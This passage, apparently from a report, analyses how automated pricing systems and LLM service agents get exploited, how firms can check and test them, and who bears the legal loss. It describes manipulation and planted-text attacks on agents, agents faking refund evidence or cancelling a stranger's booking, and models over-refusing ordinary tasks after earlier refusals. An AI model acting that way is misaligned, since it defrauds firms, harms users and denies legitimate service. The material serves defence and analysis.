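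In the first experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions, either with or without the trader. Without the trader, a bettor could typically guarantee a profit of 0.331 per unit staked on a claim and its negation. With it, the figure fell to 0.003. But Dragonevskiy found that two of the four runs avoided contradictions in useless ways. One way was to give every claim a probability of 0.5, and the other was to give confident answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

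Adding a calibration term fixed most of this. The term penalises the model for the squared difference between its probability and the truth on claims whose truth is known. With this term, eight of ten runs met a stability standard set in advance, and one of the other two missed it narrowly. The guaranteed profit from inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained on the factual questions alone, and factual accuracy did not fall.

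The calibration term accounts for part of the improvement on negation, since it alone lowered the profit there to 0.118. It did not reduce contradictions between question formats. The improvement on those came from the trader, with average profit falling from 0.116 to 0.041.

The results for a model with 7 billion parameters are harder to interpret. Even before this training, it showed almost no incoherence within a single format, at least partly because it was overconfident. A firm that trains for coherence without also checking accuracy and confidence may avoid a small guaranteed loss but make a larger loss likely.

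### Quoting a spread

A dealer who buys slightly below the stated price and sells slightly above it can tolerate some incoherence. For the stock forecasts, the necessary margin on each side is the guaranteed profit per unit staked, about 0.0111:

| Event | Stated probability | System buys at | System sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range | 0.4000 | 0.3889 | 0.4111 |
| Second range | 0.3833 | 0.3722 | 0.3944 |
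| Either range | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | 0.8278 |

A bettor now pays 0.4111 and 0.3944 for the two parts and receives 0.8056 for the whole, so there is no profit apart from rounding. In general, no Dutch book exists if some coherent set of probabilities fits within all the spreads, as 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 just do here.

Every customer pays for this protection, including those who would never look for a contradiction. Someone who buys the first contract pays 2.8 percent more than the stated probability. The same margin adds 56 percent on a contract with a stated probability of 0.02.

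The necessary spread depends on the model. Against GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found an average guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days, so a margin of that size would usually be enough. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 0.20 just to cover the average guaranteed profit against it. At that margin, it would sell a contract with a stated probability of 0.50 for 0.70, so few people would buy.

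A spread wide enough to protect a system against bets that exploit its contradictions doesn't protect it against bets that exploit its errors. If a system assigns a probability of 0.90 to an event that happens half the time, a margin of 0.01 lowers an informed bettor's average gain only from 0.40 to 0.39. Dragonevskiy suggests training models to quote wider spreads where they know less, but has not yet tested this.

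Shops can apply the same idea without probabilities. GameStop could have prevented its loophole with a check that blocks any buy-back offer that, with all bonuses included, exceeds the company's lowest selling price for the item. The company would lose some promotions, and the check can't find a gap between two firms, as in the lens example.

### Pricing rules that are harder to steer

An opponent that tries to steer a learner with no swap regret can earn no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Deng and colleagues note that a known construction can turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The construction runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner chose that option.

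In the earlier game with Left, Middle and Right, the copy responsible for Right would calculate that Middle would have earned 1 per round in the rounds where Right earned nothing. The software would soon switch to Middle, and the opponent would lose 2 per round instead of gaining 2. The disadvantage is slower learning, since each copy has less experience to draw on. The guarantee also doesn't apply to frozen rules like the ones Rocher and colleagues' attacker mapped.

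Price floors and ceilings limit the damage from any reaction rule, whether or not the software learns. Suppose a shop paid 70 for a lens, and its software undercuts the cheapest rival by 1, down to a floor of 60. An agent that posts a sham low price can then buy the lens for 60, and the shop loses 10. A floor of 70 prevents that loss, but it also stops the shop from matching a rival's genuine clearance price below 70, so honest customers miss out on the discount.

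If the biology book's price had started at $100, a ceiling of $200 would have stopped its rise after three rounds of repricing. Ceilings can also protect customers from sellers who raise a rival's price on purpose. When a seller resets its price to 20 to pull an undercutting rival up from 12, a ceiling of 16 on the rival's price lowers the average price over the cycle from about 16 to about 14. But the rival has little reason to adopt a ceiling, because it profits from the higher prices too.

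Some rules respond to the wrong input. The Norwegian market maker moved its price as far for a trade of 10 shares as for one of 1,000. If the price had moved in proportion to trade size, by 0.10 per 1,000 shares, the trader in the earlier example would have lost about 104 instead of gaining 302, and ordinary small traders would have paid slightly less.

### Checking actions outside the conversation

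A service agent is easiest to exploit when the model that talks to the customer also makes the binding decision. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy in τ²-bench states twice that the booking system doesn't check whether a cancellation follows the rules. A customer who persuades the model to cancel a flight therefore faces no further check.

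Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, added a separate check. They had a language model translate a written policy into simple rules in advance, and ordinary code then applied the rules to every proposed action. The code relies on the firm's records and the customer's own messages. It ignores what the agent says, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by wrongly stating that the customer has confirmed. They tested the check on an agent built on a fairly small open-weight model, with these results:

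| Test | Changes to records that broke the policy | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no check | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| Airline, with check | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail, no check | 30.8% | 52.4% |
| Retail, with check | 6.9% | 50.2% |

Both differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. The airline improvement was clearer when success meant getting a task right on every one of two, three or four tries. The 66.3 percent figure applies if every change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the unprotected agent broke the policy 36.8 percent of the time.

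The check also refuses some legitimate requests. Yu and colleagues replayed it on tasks that the unprotected airline agent had completed correctly and found that it would have refused 43 actions. At least four of these refusals were wrong, because the policy bans flight changes on the cheapest tickets but allows cabin upgrades, and the rule blocked both.

A mistranslated rule can do a lot of harm. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The translation turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue, which would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. Replaying old conversations caught the mistake before anyone used the rule.

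Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared fixed checks with a second language model that reads the whole conversation before approving an action. They split 50 airline tasks into 24 that the agent should refuse and 26 that it should carry out. The table shows the share that each agent handled correctly in all four tries, with the tasks to refuse first and those to carry out second:

| Agent | No check | Fixed checks | Second model |
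|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75% and 19% | 88% and 19% | 100% and 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% and 50% | 100% and 19% | 100% and 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% and 23% | 79% and 12% | 100% and 23% |

Fixed checks reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on legitimate requests by more than half, although it already refused almost everything it should without them. The checks used only the proposed action as input, so they could not determine whether the customer had agreed to it. Fixed checks may have done better in Yu and colleagues' test partly because their code tracks confirmations and their weaker agent had more mistakes to prevent.

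A second model is slower and costs more to run. When Yu and colleagues built a similar one, conversations took 74 percent longer than with their fixed check, with no significant difference in task success. The second model can also be persuaded, as the AI manager in the newsroom shop was when it accepted forged board minutes.

Most of the simulated customers in these main comparisons were not trying to manipulate the agent. Both kinds of check helped only a little against the prepared customers that Hashemi Rad and colleagues used. The researchers also scored how well agents refused improper requests while still completing related honest ones. Fixed checks raised this score by 8.6 points on average, while the second model raised it by only 2.0. With two of the strongest agents, the second model slightly lowered the score, so part of its extra caution affected honest customers.

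Checks of this kind can't establish facts that the firm doesn't know. For example, software can look up when a customer bought a vase, but not whether it arrived broken.

### Limits and memory across conversations

A firm that can't verify a claim can still limit how often and how much it pays. For example, limiting an automated claimant to three tries instead of ten would cut its chance of success against the most resistant model in the earlier retry calculation from 49 to 18 percent. Capping the total value of a customer's unverified claims protects the firm more, because the cap applies no matter how persuasive the claims are.

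Such limits only work if the firm can tell that several claims come from the same customer. The fraudster in the Hengshan fruit case had 75 phones for a little over 100 orders, so a per-phone limit might hardly have affected him. Limits tied to payment cards or delivery addresses are harder to evade, but they can also restrict honest people who share a household.

A firm can also store its first decision on an order and repeat it whenever the same claim comes back, whether by chat, email or telephone. In the hot-water example, the guest's chance of a refund would then stay at one half, however often an agent asked. But an honest guest who was unlucky the first time would be stuck with the refusal, so the firm needs an appeal route that accepts new evidence.

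Keeping this memory in the model's context can cause two problems. First, earlier refusals can make some models refuse ordinary tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrongly refused 0.6 percent of such tasks with no earlier refusals in its context and 12.8 percent after 20, while one of the Qwen models stayed below 1 percent. Second, earlier conversations can help a manipulator, since the agents in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' test gave in to manipulation more often after an honest request. Storing past decisions in a database that ordinary code consults should avoid both problems, because the model doesn't have to read the old conversations.

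Agents that write their own lessons from past cases can also learn the wrong ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes an agent that reads on a forum that customers who return many goods are cheats, then adopts a rule to decline refund-only requests from anyone who returns more than 15 percent of purchases. Wrong lessons can also favour dishonest customers, as when an agent concludes from past small refunds that paying such claims is always cheaper than disputing them.

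### Human review of large and frequent claims

A $50 threshold on each claim lets ten claims of $49 through without human review. If the threshold is instead a running total of $100 per customer over 90 days, the software pays the first two claims and a person reviews the third. The same rule would delay an honest customer who received three broken parcels.

Reviewers also need evidence. The law professor whom Xiao interviewed wants them to compare the buyer's pictures with the merchant's packing video, the original product photographs and the delivery records. A lawyer in the same article notes that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy the information that would show where they came from. She adds that merchants who appeal often get scripted replies and can't reach a person. A platform could fix both problems without changing any refund decision.

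Zhang argues that customer-service systems should also let staff approve sensitive actions and undo mistakes. If a firm issues refunds as store credit that can't be used for three days, it has that time to notice a pattern of exploitation. But honest customers also have to wait, and some of them need the money.

### Testing with agents that seek a profit

Before deployment, a firm can have an agent try to exploit a copy of its system and reward the agent for the money it extracts. Unlike a checklist of known tricks, this test requires the agent to discover which gaps are worth money. The amount extracted is also a better measure than the number of improper discounts, because a system that gives fewer of them can start losing money in other ways, as happened in Anthropic's office shop.

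Dragonevskiy built a small version of such a tester. A simple neural network divided its stake between four bets that guaranteed a profit and four decoys that did not. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features such as negation words, and it received no labels showing which bets were genuine. During training, the share of its stake on genuine bets rose from about 50 to 75 percent. Training a model against this tester removed about as much incoherence as training against the exact calculation.

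Weak tests understate how easily agents can be exploited. Nakash and colleagues found that service agents looked safer when tested with an ordinary simulated customer than they were against an attacker that planned around the policy. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found a similar gap. In their test, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 12 to 14 percent of the time against four simpler methods, including standard persuasion techniques, and 28 percent of the time against customers with a prepared strategy. A firm that had tried only the simpler methods would have underestimated the failure rate by half.

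A firm can measure how good its tester is by planting flaws. Suppose it plants ten, and the tester finds six of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 20 real ones and the tester has missed about eight. But staff tend to plant the kinds of flaw they can imagine, so the number of real flaws is probably higher.

Passing such a test proves little about a stronger agent. If a tester fails in 300 independent tries, the firm can be fairly confident only that the tester's success rate is below about 1 percent. An automated claimant can still profit from retrying at that rate.

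More importantly, a test result applies only to the strategies the tester tried. In Microsoft's coffee-bean market, GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 ordinary negotiations, yet it sometimes did when the buyer used strategies drawn from Wikipedia articles. Additional ordinary negotiations would not have revealed this. A stronger agent may think of strategies that today's testers can't. A firm also has to repeat its tests after every model update, since an update can change the system's biases.

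Caps work however clever the attacker is. If a firm pays each customer at most $100 a year in unverified claims, an agent that finds a better argument still gets no more than that per identity. The firm can use tests to find flaws it can fix, and caps to limit the losses from flaws it has missed.

### Keeping the rules secret

Keeping a policy secret makes it harder to plan arguments around it, but the prepared customers in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' test caused many failures without seeing the policy. An agent can learn a policy's limits by making requests and noting the refusals.

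Thresholds are especially easy to discover. If software pays small claims at once and sends larger ones to a person, the speed of payment reveals which side of the threshold a claim fell on. An agent that halves the range of possible thresholds with each claim can find one between $1 and $256 to the nearest dollar in about eight claims.

A random threshold is harder to learn than a fixed secret one. If the software picks a new threshold between $30 and $70 for each claim, a $49 claim goes to a person about half the time, and an agent can't use probing to make sure it avoids review. Two honest customers with identical claims may then wait different lengths of time. This is also an inconsistency, but it affects only who gets checked and needn't change who gets paid.

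Fixed checks depend less on secrecy. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated banking assistant, using planted text written with full knowledge of the rules to try to redirect payments. The attacker reached its goal in none of the 144 cases with the check, compared with 50 without it. In seven of the 144, the agent did send money to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. Publishing rules like these also lets honest customers see why the software refused them.

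Secrecy seems most useful for the signals a firm uses to detect fraud, such as how it links accounts. The case for hiding refund terms is much weaker, because honest customers rely on them.

### Identifying agents

Some people want agents to identify themselves to the systems they deal with. The main argument is that per-customer limits fail if one person can send a hundred agents under different names.

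A label that agents add voluntarily would do little to prevent this, because dishonest users would leave it out. Honest users who included it might face slower service or higher prices. Proof that an agent acts for a particular verified person would be stronger, but it would require customers to give up some privacy and could exclude people without the right documents or bank account. Some customers also have honest reasons to stay anonymous, as Disney did when it bought land.

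Identifying agents can also expose customers to exploitation. A sales phrase that sways one model may have no effect on another, so a seller that knows which model an agent uses can choose wording that works on it. To enforce limits per customer, a firm only needs to know whether two agents act for the same person, so an identification scheme could confirm that without revealing which model each agent uses.

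## Who bears the loss, and what the law says

None of these protections is complete, so some exploitable decisions will still cost a firm money. The firm can try to recover the loss by raising its prices, claiming on insurance, or undoing the transaction. If it tries to undo the transaction, the law determines whether the mistaken decision stands.

### Where a loss ends up

Suppose a shop with 20,000 orders a year loses $1,800 to false refund claims. An extra 9 cents per order would cover the loss. If the shop's competitors lose money in the same way, prices will probably rise everywhere and honest customers will pay. If only this shop has the flaw, customers can buy elsewhere, so its owners will bear most of the loss.

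Insurance suits large single losses better than small repeated ones. Suppose an agent obtains 65 false refunds of $35 from one shop, or $2,275 in total, and the shop's policy has a $1,000 deductible for each loss. The insurer pays nothing if each refund counts as a separate loss, and $1,275 if they all count as one.

Payment companies can also move a loss back to the shop. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card issuer can reclaim the money through the shop's bank, so a shop that refuses a false refund claim may lose the money anyway.

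The agent's own user often bears the loss. If a shopping agent overpays, the sale usually stands, because courts seldom undo a sale just because the buyer got a bad deal. A user whose agent found a low price can also lose if the firm cancels the sale after the user has made plans that depend on it.

### When a mistaken decision binds the firm

A firm can't normally escape a contract just because no employee saw it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses an English case from 2007 about software that sold insurance through brokers. The software calculated quotes from criteria the insurers had set and issued a policy when the customer accepted. The English court held that the policy bound the insurer even before the insurer knew about it.

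There must first be a contract. In many countries, a price on a website only invites customers to make an offer, so the shop can still refuse an order it has not accepted. Once it accepts, it may have to deliver the lens for 80 even if it meant to charge 110.

The main exception is when the buyer knows the price is a mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, an online shop offered printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The courts released the shop from the sales because the buyers knew about the error. A lens priced at 0.80 would be a similar case, but one priced at 80 could easily be a genuine bargain.

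This exception depends on what the buyer knew, so it is hard to apply when programs made the deal and nobody saw the price until later.

### Quoine v. B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and a company called B2C2 used software to trade on it. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which accounted for about 98 percent of the market-making on the exchange. The program stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and by 19 April few offers remained.

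Because of the shortage, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, so it bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other traders' offers, but there were now too few, so it used a default its programmer had set of 10 bitcoin for each ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

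Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract, because under its terms a completed order was irreversible. Quoine had also posted a warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. The majority rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the programs had worked as their designers intended, so the customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades. Second, even if this mistake could have counted in law, B2C2 had not known about it.

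The majority judged what B2C2 knew by what its programmer knew, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2 could have lost if he had chosen the default price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and meaning to profit from that. It could also have lost if he had learned of the fault before the trades and left the program running to exploit it. But he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he learned of the fault only after the trades.

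The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told the circumstances. He thought the answer was obvious, because B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, because that would have harmed no third party and cost B2C2 only a windfall.

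The majority's rule lets traders rely on a completed trade, but it favours a programmer who never considers how the program might profit from other people's errors. Mance's rule avoids that result when the error is enormous. It gives less guidance about a price that is 30 percent too low, which a reasonable buyer might take for a discount.

Language models make the majority's approach harder to apply because they can give different answers to the same input, and nobody writes code that sets the price. The developer trains the model, another company may write its standing instructions, and the user gives it a goal. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that might have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how the law might develop for systems that work without human supervision.

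The majority considered the knowledge of whoever ran a program as well as that of its programmer, so courts could consider what an agent's user knew. A user who tells an agent to find pricing errors and buy before the shop notices resembles a programmer who sets out to exploit mistakes, but a user who asks for the cheapest lens does not, even if the agent makes the same purchase.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

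While the customers in *Quoine* had dealt with B2C2 only through software, *Moffatt* involved a person who relied on information from a firm's software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount without success.

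In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

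The decision would not help a customer who had manipulated the chatbot. Moffatt won a claim for *negligent misrepresentation* by showing that the airline had carelessly given false information, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Someone who invents a company rule to win a discount can't reasonably rely on the chatbot's agreement. The customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a British shop's chatbot to raise its discount to 80 percent would also struggle to show reasonable reliance.

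A manipulator may have lost nothing. Damages for a false statement are meant to put customers where they would have been without it. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, so the false statement caused a loss. But a customer who would have paid full price anyway is no worse off when the firm refuses to honour a discount.

The decision has limited force even for honest customers. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a company that provided its terms might do better.

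### When exploitation becomes illegal

Fraud generally requires a dishonest false statement made for gain. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers statements submitted to a machine, so a claimant can't defend themselves by arguing that no human was deceived. An agent doesn't make a false statement by repeatedly rewording a true complaint until a system approves it, but it does if it sends a fake photograph. A Chinese court convicted a man of fraud for sending fake pictures of rotten fruit. A fake photograph of a vase that really did arrive broken is a harder case, because the customer was entitled to the money.

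Market manipulation usually involves sending other traders a false signal. US law on futures trading bans spoofing, and the EU's market abuse rules also cover orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Trading on a program's predictable reactions is not necessarily illegal, as the Norwegian traders' acquittal showed. These rules apply to financial markets, so a sham listing for a lens would raise questions of fraud or competition law instead. (The US case over Amazon's Project Nessie is likewise about competition.)

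Unauthorised access means using a computer system without permission, and a user's permission may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company had broken the federal computer crime law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. A bank that tells an agent's developer to stay out of its customers' accounts could make a similar argument. The gym agent that cancelled a stranger's place raises a different problem, because the software allowed the cancellation but nobody with authority over that booking had agreed to it.

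Many of these offences depend on what a person knew or intended. If an agent fakes a photograph without its user's knowledge, the user has probably committed no crime, and the agent can't be prosecuted. The developer may not have intended it either. A shop could still ask for its money back, since a claim to recover a mistaken payment generally doesn't require proof of dishonesty.

Ignorance is a weaker defence if the user chose it. The Singapore court noted that contract law treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. Someone who tells an agent to get a refund "whatever it takes", and then avoids reading what it sends, could struggle to claim innocence. A user who learns about the fake photograph and keeps the refund is in an even worse position.

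### The dispute over agents in bank accounts

Banks have begun to contest who is responsible when an agent spends a customer's money. In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that agents were developing faster than consumer protections. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks found that customers were unsure whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong. The banks also warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. Their planned proposals included disclosing when an agent is involved in a transaction.

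A month later, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that major US banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, which broke the bank's terms.

Several banks then made their terms stricter. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, describes Wells Fargo's new terms, which treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its mandate. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep proof to show the bank on request, and remains responsible until the bank has been told. Citi's terms make customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent, but exclude Citi's own agents. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) also reports Wells Fargo's change.

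The banks have a reasonable argument, because they can't vet an agent that logs in as the customer. They also have a commercial interest in keeping such agents out. As Colliander notes, agents that move savings to whichever account pays the most interest would make deposits more expensive for banks.

US law limits what these terms can do. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days usually loses no more than $50. But if a customer gives someone access to the account, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Colliander reports that neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining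 whether the banks' liability policies were unfair.

The United Kingdom has a different gap. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from December 2026 by a British security think tank, imagines a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. The business could seek a refund in two ways:

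1. It could say that the payment was unauthorised. The bank could reply that the business had agreed in advance to let the agent pay invoices. It isn't clear whether that consent covers a payment to an account the fraudster supplied.
2. It could use the rules introduced in October 2024 for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. These rules cover very small businesses, but they refer to deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

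RUSI therefore argues that the payment may not qualify under either route, because it may count as authorised under the first and involve too little human involvement for the second. The first route seems more promising if the business had limited the agent to paying known suppliers at verified account numbers, because the payment would then have gone beyond what the business had agreed to.

In the European Union, revised product liability rules that treat software as a product are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. They would therefore usually not cover the loss when an agent overpays for a lens or sends money to a fraudster.

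### What each liability rule encourages

A liability rule also affects who takes precautions. Suppose that 100,000 people use the same agent, and that it makes false refund claims worth $500,000 a year without their knowledge. Each user could prevent this by reading every claim, which would take $20 worth of time a year. Shops could halve the losses by spending $100,000 on better checks, and the developer could cut them by 80 percent by spending $200,000 on the agent. If shops eventually discover every false claim, the results are:

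| Who has to pay | Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Shops | Better checks | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Developer | Safer agent | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Users do nothing because each would have to spend $20 to avoid an average liability of $5. They might choose a safer agent instead, but only if they could tell which one was safer.

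Making the developer pay works best here because one repair protects every shop, but it depends on shops discovering the false claims. If they discover only one in five, the developer expects to pay $100,000, and a safer agent would reduce that by only $80,000. The developer would not spend $200,000 on a safer agent unless shops discovered at least half of the false claims. Shops bear every loss they don't discover under any liability rule, so they always have some reason to check.

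Developer liability has other drawbacks. A developer can't easily control what users ask for, and one that gives its agent away as open-source software may have no money to pay claims. A developer that fears lawsuits might also restrict its agent so much that it doesn't pursue refunds customers are owed.

Leaving the loss with the exploited firm, as both *Quoine* and *Moffatt* do, gives it a reason to test its software and set clear terms. But if the other side can keep whatever it gains, people also have a reason to spend money searching for errors, and the firm may recover its losses from honest customers. If firms could instead cancel every mistaken sale, a shop could be careless with its prices, keep the sales that suited it and cancel the rest.

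The user chooses the agent and decides how much it may spend, so some liability would encourage users to set sensible limits. Requiring users to return what their agents gained through false claims seems fair even if the users didn't know about the claims, and it removes the reason to choose a dishonest agent. Liability for much larger losses is harder to justify. As the marketing professor Kacy Kim put it in remarks that Colliander quotes, consumers approve goals rather than every click.

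The law can also divide a loss. The UK's 2024 rules make the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half of a fraud victim's refund, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. A similar split between banks and developers would give both a reason to stop deceived agents from paying.

The consultant Elaine Duffus raises a case that the new bank terms handle badly. A customer withdraws an agent's permission and can prove it, but the agent carries on. Making that customer pay would not prevent such losses, because the customer has already taken every precaution available. The developer could have made the agent stop, and the bank could have offered a way to block it.
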